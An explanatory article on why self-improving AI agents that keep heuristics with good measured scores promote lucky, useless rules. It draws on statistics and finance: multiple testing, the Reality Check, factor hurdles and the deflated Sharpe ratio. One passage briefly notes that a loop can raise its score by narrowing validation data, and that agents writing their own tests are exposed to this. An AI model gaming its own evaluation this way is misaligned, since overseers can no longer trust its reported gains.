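# Selection bias when AI agents keep the rules that worked

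## How a useless rule comes to look good

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it work through a task in many steps, such as searching a database, editing a file and sending a reply. Many agents learn from experience without changing the model itself. Such an agent writes down a heuristic, tries it, and keeps it if good results follow. A heuristic is a reusable rule of thumb, which can be an extra instruction in the prompt, a workflow or a piece of code. Some agents store their heuristics in a skill library and retrieve them for later tasks. Others edit their whole harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that shape how the model acts.

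An agent that tries many heuristics and keeps the ones that worked will keep some that were only lucky, because results depend partly on chance. The more heuristics it tries, the more luck inflates the best one's results. This statistical problem is much older than AI. Finance researchers faced it decades ago, when computers made it easy to test many trading rules on past prices, and they developed ways to measure the luck and correct for it.

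### The promotion loop

Suppose an agent answers a shop's customer emails. The shop has set aside 40 old emails for testing, and the agent resolves 24 of them, or 60%, with its current instructions. The agent then proposes a new instruction, such as "restate the customer's problem in the first sentence", answers the 40 emails again and resolves 27. It keeps the instruction and moves on to the next idea.

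The 40 emails are the evaluation set. The version in use is the incumbent, the proposed version is the candidate, and the decision to keep a candidate is a promotion. Each scoring of a candidate counts as one trial, whether or not the candidate is promoted. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that the same "keep-if-better" step appears in prompt optimizers, in agents that revise their memories and tools, and in systems that search for better programs. The agent often writes several candidates per round. For each candidate, the loop subtracts the incumbent's result from the candidate's on every task and averages the differences. It promotes the candidate with the largest average if that average is above zero.

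AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" is a well-known loop of this type. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments on the training of a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that improved the training time. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The 11% is the more informative number because the larger model played no part in choosing the changes. It is good evidence that the changes helped as a group, but it doesn't show how many of them helped individually, since a few could have produced the gain while a fair number did nothing.

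### True performance and measured score

An agent's true performance is its average result over all tasks of the kind it will meet, not just the ones at hand. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write this as V(A) for an agent A. The true improvement from replacing incumbent A with candidate B is then V(B) − V(A), and promoting B is a false promotion when that difference is zero or negative.

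Nobody observes V directly. The loop has only a measured score, the average over the evaluation set, which equals V plus some error. Researchers get a cleaner estimate from a held-out set of tasks that neither the agent nor the promotion rule ever uses. The optimism gap is the improvement on the evaluation set minus the improvement on the held-out set. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that have the same answer when there is no search: which candidate looked best on the tasks used in the search, and how well this kind of search will do when someone deploys its result on new tasks.

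The error has more than one source. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits it into parts whose variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of tasks. Emails differ in difficulty, and another 40 equally typical ones might include more easy cases. Prediction variance comes from the model, which generates text by random sampling and may answer the same email well on one run and badly on the next. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction variance, but reducing data variance requires more tasks.

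Both can be large compared with the gains people hope to detect. Wang's example is HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their overall scores must differ by about 11 points to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. Comparing the models problem by problem (a paired comparison) lowers this threshold to 8 points because it cancels much of the difference in difficulty. Also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

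Agents tend to be noisy because an early difference in one step changes everything after it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Over ten runs of the same agent, the gap between the lowest and highest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the model's temperature (the parameter that controls random sampling) to zero did not remove the spread. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so these figures exclude data noise. In the experiments in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), run-to-run noise accounted for about 54% of the variance in agents' scores, more than all differences between configurations combined.

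The noise isn't always that large. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reports a standard deviation of 1.21 points when one agent repeated the whole test, and 0.95 points when a language model judge graded a fixed set of runs three times. The error therefore needs to be measured for each test, including the variation in the judge's grading.

### Twenty useless edits

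Suppose every instruction the shop's agent thinks of is useless, so true performance stays at exactly 60% with any of them. A candidate's score on 40 emails still varies, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or about 7.7 points. A single candidate has a 44% chance of resolving at least 25 emails, which beats an incumbent that resolved 24, and about a one in eight chance of resolving at least 28 (70%).

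When the agent tries many candidates and looks at the best, the scores climb:

| Useless candidates tried | Average best score on 40 tasks | Average best score on 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 68% | 63% |
| 20 | 74% | 65% |
| 100 | 79% | 66% |

No row shows a real improvement. If the shop promotes the best of 20 rules and tries it on new emails, it will still resolve 60% of them on average. The 14-point drop is selection luck, the part of a winner's score that comes from being the best of many noisy scores.

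The table somewhat overstates the effect because it treats the candidates' errors as independent. Rewrites of one instruction, tried on the same tasks, tend to succeed and fail together. In Hu and Tang's runs, roughly half of the noise variance in a candidate's measured gain was specific to that candidate, and the rest was shared by all candidates in the round. With a similar split, the measured score of the best of 20 candidates would exceed its true performance by about 10 points instead of 14.

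The effect has two names. "Winner's curse" comes from competitive bidding, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest offer is likely to have underestimated the cost. "Optimizer's curse" comes from Smith and Winkler (2006). *The Optimizer's Curse* shows that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because the selection itself introduces a bias. The value of the chosen option tends to be overestimated, but the choice itself need not be a bad one, as Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse*.

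Real differences between the options weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper's simulation, give figures for a choice among three options. When the three are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the excess falls to 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.07. Adding more options strengthens the curse. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an explainer of the paper, quotes an excess of about two standard deviations for the winner among 30 equally good options.

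Hu and Tang measured the same effect in working loops, where small Qwen2.5 language models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. Each round had four candidates, and 600 held-out items gave an estimate of true performance. With 16 tasks in the evaluation set, the loops' final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. On the bank queries, loops with 16 tasks raised their own score by 12.5 points on average, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

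### Three sources of false promotion

Sun and colleagues name three sources of false promotions. The table shows one of them, within-round selection, in which several candidates compete at once and one wins because of a lucky score.

Even an agent that proposes only one candidate per round risks promoting a useless one each time, and over hundreds of rounds some will get through. Hu and Tang work out an extreme case in which every candidate is slightly harmful and each round uses fresh tasks. The loop keeps promoting candidates at a steady rate, and each promotion looks like a gain while true performance falls. Reusing the same tasks partly prevents this decline, because the next candidate has to beat an incumbent's score that was inflated by luck. In their runs with 16 tasks, when the incumbent had itself won an earlier round, promotions overstated the gain by 5.2 points, compared with the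 9.7 points their model gives for fresh tasks. The inflated score may also keep out real improvements, but Hu and Tang could not establish whether it did.

Adaptive dependence is the error that arises when earlier results on the evaluation set shape later candidates. Suppose the agent reads its failures on the 40 emails and adds the instruction "if the customer mentions a blue kettle, offer a replacement". This resolves one more email and raises the score by 2.5 points. The instruction will help almost no future customers, but a second run on the same 40 emails would show the same gain. In Hu and Tang's first runs, the agents saw failures from the evaluation set. For the main study, Hu and Tang drew the failures from a separate pool of 256 items, so that the candidates would not be based on the same tasks used to score them.

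Within-round selection and repeated testing would occur even with new tasks in every round, and standard methods correct for both by counting the tests. Adaptive dependence comes from reusing tasks, and counting the tests does not remove it, because standard tests assume that whoever wrote the candidate had not seen the data. Shawn (2026) writes in *PACE* that an agent that keeps every apparent gain on one small reused set "*p-hacks itself*", like researchers who try one analysis after another until something looks significant. A bigger evaluation set helps less than one might hope, because its noise shrinks only with the square root of its size, while the number of comparisons keeps growing as long as the agent runs.

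### The vocabulary of multiple testing

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the candidate were no better than the incumbent. For pass-or-fail tasks, Sun and colleagues compute it with a paired sign test, which ignores every task on which the two versions agree. Suppose the candidate alone resolves 9 emails and the incumbent alone resolves 3. If the candidate were no better, each of these 12 emails would be like a fair coin toss, and the probability of 9 or more heads in 12 tosses is 0.073. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a gain of 6 emails in 40, or 15 percentage points, would not count as statistically significant.

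The 0.05 threshold is meant for a single test. An agent that runs 20 independent tests of useless candidates at that threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false promotion. The chance of at least one false promotion in a group of tests is called the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction limits this rate by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 candidates would need a p-value below 0.0025. A more lenient method is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of promotions that are false. An agent that can tolerate a few useless instructions among many good ones may reasonably use this method instead.

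Making a rule stricter reduces its statistical power, the probability that it detects a real improvement of a given size. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, a Bonferroni-style rule made no false promotions but ended with a true gain of only 2.35 points, while their own rule also made none and reached 7.02. Testing agents with enough power can take many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling similar coding agents apart on a single task takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

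### How many of the winners are lucky

The share of promotions that are false depends on how many candidates are truly good, how noisy the score is, and how many candidates the agent tries. In the shop example, suppose the agent proposes 100 instructions, of which 10 raise performance from 60% to 70% and 90 do nothing. The shop keeps every instruction that resolves at least 28 of the 40 emails. About 12 of the useless instructions will reach that score by chance, and so will about 6 of the good ones. About two thirds of the promotions are therefore false, even though every promoted instruction showed a measured gain of at least 10 points.

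If 50 of the 100 instructions had been good, the same rule would let through about 6 useless ones and 29 good ones, so fewer than a fifth of the promotions would be false. Reducing noise helps even more. With 400 emails and the bar still at 70%, almost no useless instructions pass, while about half of the good ones do.

The number of candidates matters most when the loop keeps only the top scorer. For example, one good instruction might have a true success rate of 70% and the useless ones 60%, with each tested on 40 emails. With 4 candidates in total, a useless one scores highest about 35% of the time. This rises to about 70% of the time with 20 candidates and nearly 90% with 100.

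Good candidates seem to be scarce once the easy gains are gone. On the question-sorting task in Hu and Tang's study, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction improved it. Across the study's settings, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced. The models that proposed the rewrites were small by current standards. Using somewhat larger ones changed these figures little, but a frontier model might do better.

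Hu and Tang's model also gives the threshold a loop should use when the average and spread of its proposals' true effects are known. Let μ be the average true effect, s the standard deviation of those effects, and e the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors are independent, the loop should promote the best candidate only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². For example, if proposals make things worse by 3 points on average and s is also 3 points, the threshold is about 20 points when e is 7.7 points and about 2 points when e is 2.4. The number of tries does not appear in the formula because μ and s already determine how sceptical to be. An agent seldom knows μ and s, though. When Hu and Tang estimated them from pilot runs and built a promotion rule on the estimates, loops with 16 tasks ended 2.1 points below plain keep-if-better, a difference that chance could explain.

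### Other ways for a rule to look better than it is

Selection luck fades when someone scores the winning rule again on new tasks, but some other faults, such as a biased measure, remain. If the shop counts an email as resolved whenever the customer does not write back, an instruction that makes customers give up will score well on these 40 emails and on any others. More data would make the score more precise without removing the bias. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists narrowing the validation data among the known ways a loop with a single score can raise that score without improving the underlying ability. Agents that write their own tests are especially exposed to this problem.

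If the correct replies to the 40 emails have leaked into the agent's memory or the model's training data, the score stays high every time the test is repeated on those emails but drops on new ones. This drop looks like the result of selection luck, but it can happen even when only one candidate was tested, so correcting for the number of tries would not account for it.

A rule can also fail because the environment has changed. For example, an agent may learn to offer refunds within 30 days, and the instruction may do well on both old and new emails before the shop shortens the period to 14 days. The agent was right to promote the instruction at the time. Held-out emails from before the change would still support it, so the fault would show only in emails from after the change.

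## Trading rules and return predictors retested on new data

Finance has the longest record of how rules chosen for their past results perform later. A researcher can test a trading rule on decades of old prices in seconds, in a simulation called a backtest, but has to wait years for new prices. Markets have only one history, so thousands of people search the same data. Economists call this data snooping, which *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) defines as using the same data more than once to choose a model or draw conclusions.

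Technical trading rules signal when to buy or sell, often for a whole market index, based on past prices and trading volumes. Return predictors are company features, such as small size or a recent price rise, used to forecast which stocks will outperform others. Researchers have retested both on data from after the original search.

### White's Reality Check

The Bonferroni correction needs only the number of tests, but it becomes too strict when the tests overlap. Two moving-average rules that differ by one day make nearly the same trades, so trying both gives luck little more than one chance. White's method, the Reality Check, measures how good the best of a particular set of rules would look if none of them had any skill:

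1. For every rule tried, including the failures, subtract the benchmark's return from the rule's return on each day, and average the differences. This average is the rule's measured edge.
2. Note the largest edge.
3. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. Blocks preserve the links between neighbouring days. Every rule gets the same days, so rules that traded alike in reality still do.
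4. Compute each rule's edge in the artificial history and subtract its real edge. The subtraction leaves only chance variation. Note the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest result exceeds the real one from step 2.

Statisticians call this kind of resampling a bootstrap. In symbols, with n days, a real edge f_k for rule k and an artificial edge f*_k, the method compares

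V = √n × max(f_k) with V* = √n × max(f*_k − f_k)

where each maximum runs over all the rules.

White tried the Reality Check on 3,654 models that forecast the daily return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each model used three of 29 technical indicators. Over 758 trading days from 1991 to 1994, the best model called the market's direction correctly 54.7% of the time, against 50.8% for a simple benchmark. Tested as if it were the only model, it had a p-value of 0.0036. The Reality Check gave 0.204, which means that if none of the models had any skill, a search of this size would still produce such a winner about one time in five. The Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.0036 by 3,654, which gives about 13, though a probability can't exceed 1. The Reality Check's correction is much smaller because the models overlap.

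A later method by Peter Hansen makes real improvements easier to detect. White's check treats every rule as if its true edge were zero, even one that lost heavily, so including terrible rules in a search raises the threshold for significance more than it should. According to Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, Hansen's method reduces the influence of rules that did significantly worse than the benchmark. It also divides each edge by its standard error, so that the most erratic rules no longer dominate the maximum.

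White's check only tests whether the best rule beats the benchmark, so Romano and Wolf offer a method for people who want to keep more than one. They first find the bar that the luckiest rule would clear only 5% of the time if every rule were useless, and accept every rule above it. They then recompute the bar for the remaining rules. The new bar is usually lower because fewer rules remain that could pass by luck. They repeat this until no more rules pass. The chance of even one false acceptance stays at about 5%, provided there are enough data.

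An agent could use the same procedure with tasks in place of days. It would need a trial ledger, a record of every trial, including the failures. White shows that this record can be compact. If researchers test each new rule on the same artificial histories, they can continue someone else's search knowing only the best result so far in the real history and in each artificial one. But the procedure takes the list of rules as given, so it does not remove adaptive dependence.

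### A century of trading rules

An investment manager once searched a United Nations CD-ROM and found that butter production in Bangladesh was historically the best single predictor of the S&P 500. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1999) examines whether technical trading rules have real predictive power or are spurious in the same way.

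Sullivan and colleagues started from an earlier study by Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron, which tested 26 technical rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986. All 26 beat the benchmark of holding cash. Sullivan and colleagues doubted that 26 was the right number to correct for, because over a century investors had tried thousands of rules, remembered those that did well and forgotten the others. A researcher who tests only a few famous rules relies on the results of that search without seeing the rules it discarded. An agent that starts from popular prompting tips is in much the same position.

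The study assembled 7,846 versions of trading rules that investors had used during the period it covered. Some buy when the price rises above its recent average, and others buy after a rise of a set percentage or when the price leaves a narrow range. The study searched the data through 1986 for rules that had worked, then retested them on new data from the following ten years.

| Market and period | Rule | Return per year | p-value ignoring the search | Reality Check p-value |
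|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | Best of 7,846 | 18.65% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | The same rule | 2.8% | 0.322 | not needed |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | Best of 7,846 in hindsight | 14.41% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | Best of 7,846 in hindsight | 9.43% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

As the last two rows show, a search of the recent data would have found a rule that earned 14% a year with a low p-value, but that rule would have failed the Reality Check, which corrects for the search.

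The first two rows are more troubling. The best rule up to 1986 bought or sold according to the average price of the last five days. It easily passed the Reality Check, which corrected for 7,846 tries, but chance could explain almost everything it earned afterwards. The Reality Check shows only that a rule had an edge in the period tested. If the market then changes, the rule can fail even though its earlier edge was real.

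Traders may also have been unable to capture much of the original edge. The simulation used each day's closing price to decide on a trade, then made the trade at that same price. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by one day, the best return over the full century fell from 17.2% to 7.8% a year, though it remained significant. The five-day rule traded about 63 times a year, so a cost of 0.27% per trade, which is probably less than traders paid in the early decades, would have eliminated its profit.

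One of their experiments resembles what a self-improving agent does. Each day, the simulated investor followed whichever rule had made the most money up to the day before. Over the full century this earned 14.9% a year, not far below the 17.2% earned by the best rule in hindsight. But it earned only 2.8% a year on the Dow from 1987 to 1996, and it lost 5.5% a year on S&P 500 futures from 1984 to 1996. Switching to the most successful rule so far did not protect the investor once such rules had lost their advantage.

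In a newer test, in 2016, Wiecki and colleagues compared trading algorithms' backtests with their later results. The algorithms came from Quantopian, an online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested them. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found the Sharpe ratio in a backtest to be a poor predictor of live returns. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap between backtested and live results both to overfitting, meaning rules fitted to chance patterns in the old data, and to changes in the market.

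In their own experiment on simulator errors, Yin and colleagues ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs on the same prices. The programs agreed exactly when trading costs were set to zero. When costs were included, five-year total returns differed by up to 3.71 percentage points for strategies that traded heavily, but by less than 0.75 points for 12 of the 15. They also found that one popular program, Backtrader, divided the user's commission rate by 100 by default. A search using a simulator that understates commissions would tend to pick rules that trade too often, and retesting those rules on new prices in the same simulator would repeat the mistake.

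### A higher hurdle for predictors

To test a predictor, researchers usually rank stocks by it and form a hypothetical portfolio that buys the stocks at one end of the ranking and sells short those at the other, betting that their prices will fall. They then compute a t-statistic, which is the portfolio's average return divided by the standard error of that average. A t-statistic of about 2 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

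In 2016, Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* that this convention no longer made sense. They collected 316 predictors, which they call factors, from 313 papers. Researchers had published about one new factor a year in the 1980s and about 18 a year by the end of the period. Because all these papers tried to explain largely the same stock returns, Harvey and colleagues treated them as one search and computed how high the hurdle should have been by 2012.

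They used three corrections. Bonferroni's is the strictest. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false discovery, but it relaxes the threshold step by step after each success. The third, named BHY after Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli, limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one, at rank b, that satisfies

p ≤ b × 0.05 / (M × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M

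and accepts everything up to that rank. The factor c makes the method valid however the tests depend on one another.

*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) gives an example of six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Five are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the first remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, the first two after Holm, and the first four after BHY.

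For the published factors, the corrections gave these hurdles:

| Correction | t-statistic needed, counting only known factors | t-statistic needed, with unseen tries estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 5% | 3.78 | 4.01 |
| Holm, 5% | 3.64 | 3.96 |
| BHY, 1% | 3.39 | 3.68 |
| BHY, 5% | 2.78 | 3.18 |

The right-hand column is an attempt to account for factors that were tried but not published. Researchers rarely publish factors that failed, so Harvey and colleagues estimated the number of failures from the distribution of published t-statistics. They concluded that 71% of all factors tried were missing from the record. Including these more than tripled the number of tries but raised the Bonferroni hurdle only from 3.78 to 4.01, because extreme values become rare so quickly. Even a rough count of the trials is therefore much better than none.

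Harvey and colleagues recommended a t-statistic above 3, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003 in a single test. A less strict version of BHY, which sets c to 1, still gave a threshold of 3.05. Momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning) and some other well-known factors pass, but company size fails all three corrections. Harvey and colleagues would accept a lower threshold for a factor derived from economic theory, because theory leaves less room for searching, but they consider 2 too low even then. They conclude that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Yin and colleagues still cited the threshold of 3 in 2026.

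Harvey and Liu also compute how much to reduce a strategy's Sharpe ratio to account for the search, rather than only whether it passes a hurdle. Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, which gives a p-value of 0.0008 in a single test. If it was the best of 200 independent tries, the chance that at least one of 200 useless strategies would do as well is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)^200, or about 0.15. In a single test, a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 would give that same p-value of 0.15, so the adjustment reduces the strategy's ratio by nearly 60%.

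Many investors cut every backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu call this a serious mistake, since luck explains much less of a very strong result than of a marginal one. Their calculation reduces a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 to about 0.7 and a ratio of 0.5 to almost zero. The deflated Sharpe ratio also corrects for the number of tries.

### What happened after publication

Corrections of this kind use the original data to estimate how much of a result is luck. McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used new data instead. They rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 published studies and followed their returns through 2013. Each predictor's return came from buying the 20% of stocks that the original study favoured and selling short the 20% at the other extreme.

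A fall in returns after a study could mean that the predictor was lucky, or that investors read the study and traded the profit away. McLean and Pontiff separated these explanations with two dates, the end of the study's data and its publication, which were 56 months apart on average. In between, the data are new but few investors know about the predictor. The possible causes of the original returns lead to different patterns:

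| If the original returns came from… | Between the two dates | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Luck alone | Fall to zero | Stay at zero |
| Wrong prices that informed investors then correct fully | No change | Fall to zero |
| A fair reward for risk | No change | No change |
| What McLean and Pontiff found | 26% lower | 58% lower |

The original returns averaged 0.58% a month, and both declines are relative to that figure. The 26% decline is an upper limit on the effect of luck, because some investors learn of a result before it appears in a journal. The remaining 32 points are therefore a lower limit on the effect of publication. McLean and Pontiff found the same pattern when they used the date a study first appeared online as a working paper instead of the journal publication date.

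Other evidence also suggests that investors traded on the studies. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks concerned, and short selling increased in stocks with low predicted returns relative to those with high predicted returns. Returns fell less where trading was expensive or risky. They fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns, but this fits both explanations because the best-looking results are likely to contain the most luck and also attract the most money.

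Harvey and colleagues think the true decline may be larger. For 12 of the 97 predictors, McLean and Pontiff could not reproduce a convincing result even in the original period. Harvey and colleagues would count these as having lost 100% of their published return. McLean and Pontiff measure declines from the returns they could reproduce, so a result that never reappeared adds little to their average. Without the 12, the declines are 28% and 59%. But some of the 12 may have failed only because McLean and Pontiff had different data or used a different test from the original study.

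*Why and how systematic strategies decay* compares the two explanations, overfitting and arbitrage, by looking for features that predict how much of its Sharpe ratio a return predictor loses. The year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in this loss, which grows by 5 percentage points with each later year. Later studies came after more searching, but more money was also ready to trade on their findings, so the year doesn't separate the two explanations. The other important features, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor, relate directly to overfitting.

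For an agent, the decline before publication is more relevant, because a customer-service instruction doesn't usually stop working just because other companies have read about it. The comparable figure from finance is therefore a decline of up to about a quarter, for results that were based on an average of 27 years of data and had passed peer review.

### Shrinkage and the dispute over luck

A loss of a quarter seems hard to reconcile with the claim that most findings are false. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, argue that luck played a small part. In 156 portfolios based on published predictors, they estimate that correcting for publication bias lowers the average return by only 12%, which they consider too little to explain the fall after publication. They also calculate that a t-statistic of 1.8, below the traditional hurdle, is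 enough for predictors that can survive journal review.

Chen and Zimmermann find that returns vary far too much across predictors for chance to have produced them all. If every predictor were useless and journals published whatever reached a t-statistic of about 2, the published values would cluster just above 2. Only about 5 in 100 would exceed 3, and about 1 in 800 would exceed 4.

The same reasoning leads to a way of correcting each result, called shrinkage. Instead of accepting or rejecting a result, shrinkage moves it toward the average of its group:

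corrected value = group average + w × (measured value − group average)

The weight w is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is that of the measurement error. The variance of the measured values is s² + e², so anyone who knows e can calculate s from it.

For example, a group of predictors might have an average return of 0.6% a month and a measurement error of 0.2 points. If their measured returns have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the weight w is 0.75, and the estimate for a predictor measured at 1.0% shrinks to 0.9%. If the standard deviation is only 0.22 points, most of the variation is noise, so the weight falls to 0.17 and the same estimate shrinks to 0.67%.

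Shrinkage moves each result toward the group average, so that average must be unbiased. If journals publish only the successes, the average of the published results is too high, and shrinkage leaves that error in place. An estimate of publication bias therefore depends on assumptions about the unpublished results.

This is also the main reason why the two sides arrive at such different hurdles. Chen and Zimmermann's 1.8 applies to predictors good enough to survive review. Harvey and colleagues try to account for everything that researchers tested. To see how much this matters, imagine 1,000 predictors, where the real ones have t-statistics centred on 3 and the useless ones have t-statistics centred on zero:

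| Real predictors among the 1,000 | Hurdle | Real ones accepted | Useless ones accepted | Share of accepted that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 88 | 32 | 27% |
| 100 | 3 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 800 | 1.8 | 708 | 7 | 1% |
| 800 | 3 | 400 | 0 | below 1% |

The low hurdle accepts far too many candidates when most of them are useless. If most are real, though, the high hurdle rejects half of the good ones and prevents hardly any mistakes. Both sides can apply the same statistics correctly and still disagree because they start from different pools of candidates.

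Harvey and colleagues estimate how many findings are false, while Chen and Zimmermann's 12% is the share of the average return that was due to luck. The 26% average decline in returns that McLean and Pontiff found could mean that a quarter of the predictors are worthless and the rest are as good as published, or that every predictor is real but returns about a quarter less than published. Either way, the decline is strong evidence against the idea that luck produced most of the published returns, and on that narrower point Chen and Zimmermann have the better case.

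An agent's measured gains usually need to be shrunk more than those of the published predictors. In the shop example, chance alone gives scores on 40 emails a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Suppose the scores of many proposed instructions have a standard deviation of 8.3 points, and the average proposal changes nothing. The weight on a measured gain is then 0.14, so a gain of 15 points shrinks to about 2. If the average proposal does harm, the corrected gain can be negative. The promotion threshold in Hu and Tang's model, −μe²/s², is the measured gain at which the shrunken estimate is zero.

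The weight is hard to estimate. With 20 proposals, the measured standard deviation is uncertain by about 1.3 points, more than the difference between 8.3 and 7.7, so the agent cannot tell whether its proposals differ in quality at all. It could pool trials from many rounds, as finance researchers pool predictors from many papers, or test each proposal on more emails.

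## The deflated Sharpe ratio: lowering a score for the number of tries

The Reality Check requires the daily returns of every rule tried and hundreds of resampled histories. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposed a formula that requires only six numbers: the winner's Sharpe ratio, the length of its record, two measures of the shape of its returns, the number of tries, and the spread of their results. The formula compares the winner with the best result expected from the same number of useless strategies. This kind of comparison is called deflation, and it is easy to apply to agents.

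### The expected best of many useless tries

Suppose someone tries N strategies that have no skill at all. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, and their measured ratios differ only by chance. The False Strategy Theorem gives the average score of the best one:

expected best ≈ √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here √V is the standard deviation of the N scores, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve that a value falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a normal variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time.

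The formula combines two levels. A single useless try has a 1 in N chance of exceeding the lower level and a 1 in 2.7 × N chance of exceeding the higher one. The average best score lies a little over halfway from the lower level to the higher one. The constant γ comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of many random draws behaves.

| Useless tries (N) | Expected best, in standard deviations | Upper bound, √(2 ln N) |
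|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 5.26 |

The expected best score grows slowly with the number of tries because extreme values on a normal curve are rare. The chance that one try exceeds x standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). About one of N tries should get that far when N × e^(−x²/2) is about 1, which makes x about √(2 ln N). Going from 100 tries to a million therefore less than doubles the best score expected from luck alone, and most of the inflation comes from the first few dozen tries.

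The approximation is good even for modest searches. A programming tutorial, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), simulated 100 useless strategies 10,000 times. The best strategy in each run averaged 2.50 standard deviations, close to the formula's 2.53.

### From a hurdle to a probability

A strategy can beat this hurdle by chance too, so the method also allows for measurement error. It does this with the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, a measure for a single strategy:

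PSR = Φ( (SR − SR*) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) )

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, SR* is the benchmark it has to beat, and T is the number of periods. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Skewness is negative when a strategy has many small gains and a few large losses. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and is 3 for normally distributed returns.

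These two terms are there because the Sharpe ratio divides one estimate by another. If a strategy occasionally suffers a huge loss, a record that happens to miss those losses will have too high an average and too low a standard deviation, and both errors raise the ratio.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is this formula with SR* set to the best Sharpe ratio expected from N useless tries. If SR* were left at zero, a useless rule picked from a large search would easily pass the test. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) generated 1,000 days of random prices, with no pattern to find, and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the stop-loss, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Tested against zero as if it were the only rule tried, it had a p-value below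 0.01.

In the tutorial's example, the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days. The variance of the 100 annual ratios is 0.5, and the best strategy's returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10.

1. Dividing 2.5 by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year, gives a daily ratio of 0.157.
2. The hurdle is 2.53 × √0.5, or 1.79 a year, which is 0.113 a day.
3. The difference between the daily figures, multiplied by √1,249, is 1.58.
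4. The denominator is √(1 + 0.472 + 0.056), or 1.24.
5. The quotient is 1.28, and Φ(1.28) is 0.90.

This falls short of the usual standard of 0.95. The same record would have just reached 0.95 after 46 tries instead of 100. The result would have been 0.94 with 100 tries and normally distributed returns.

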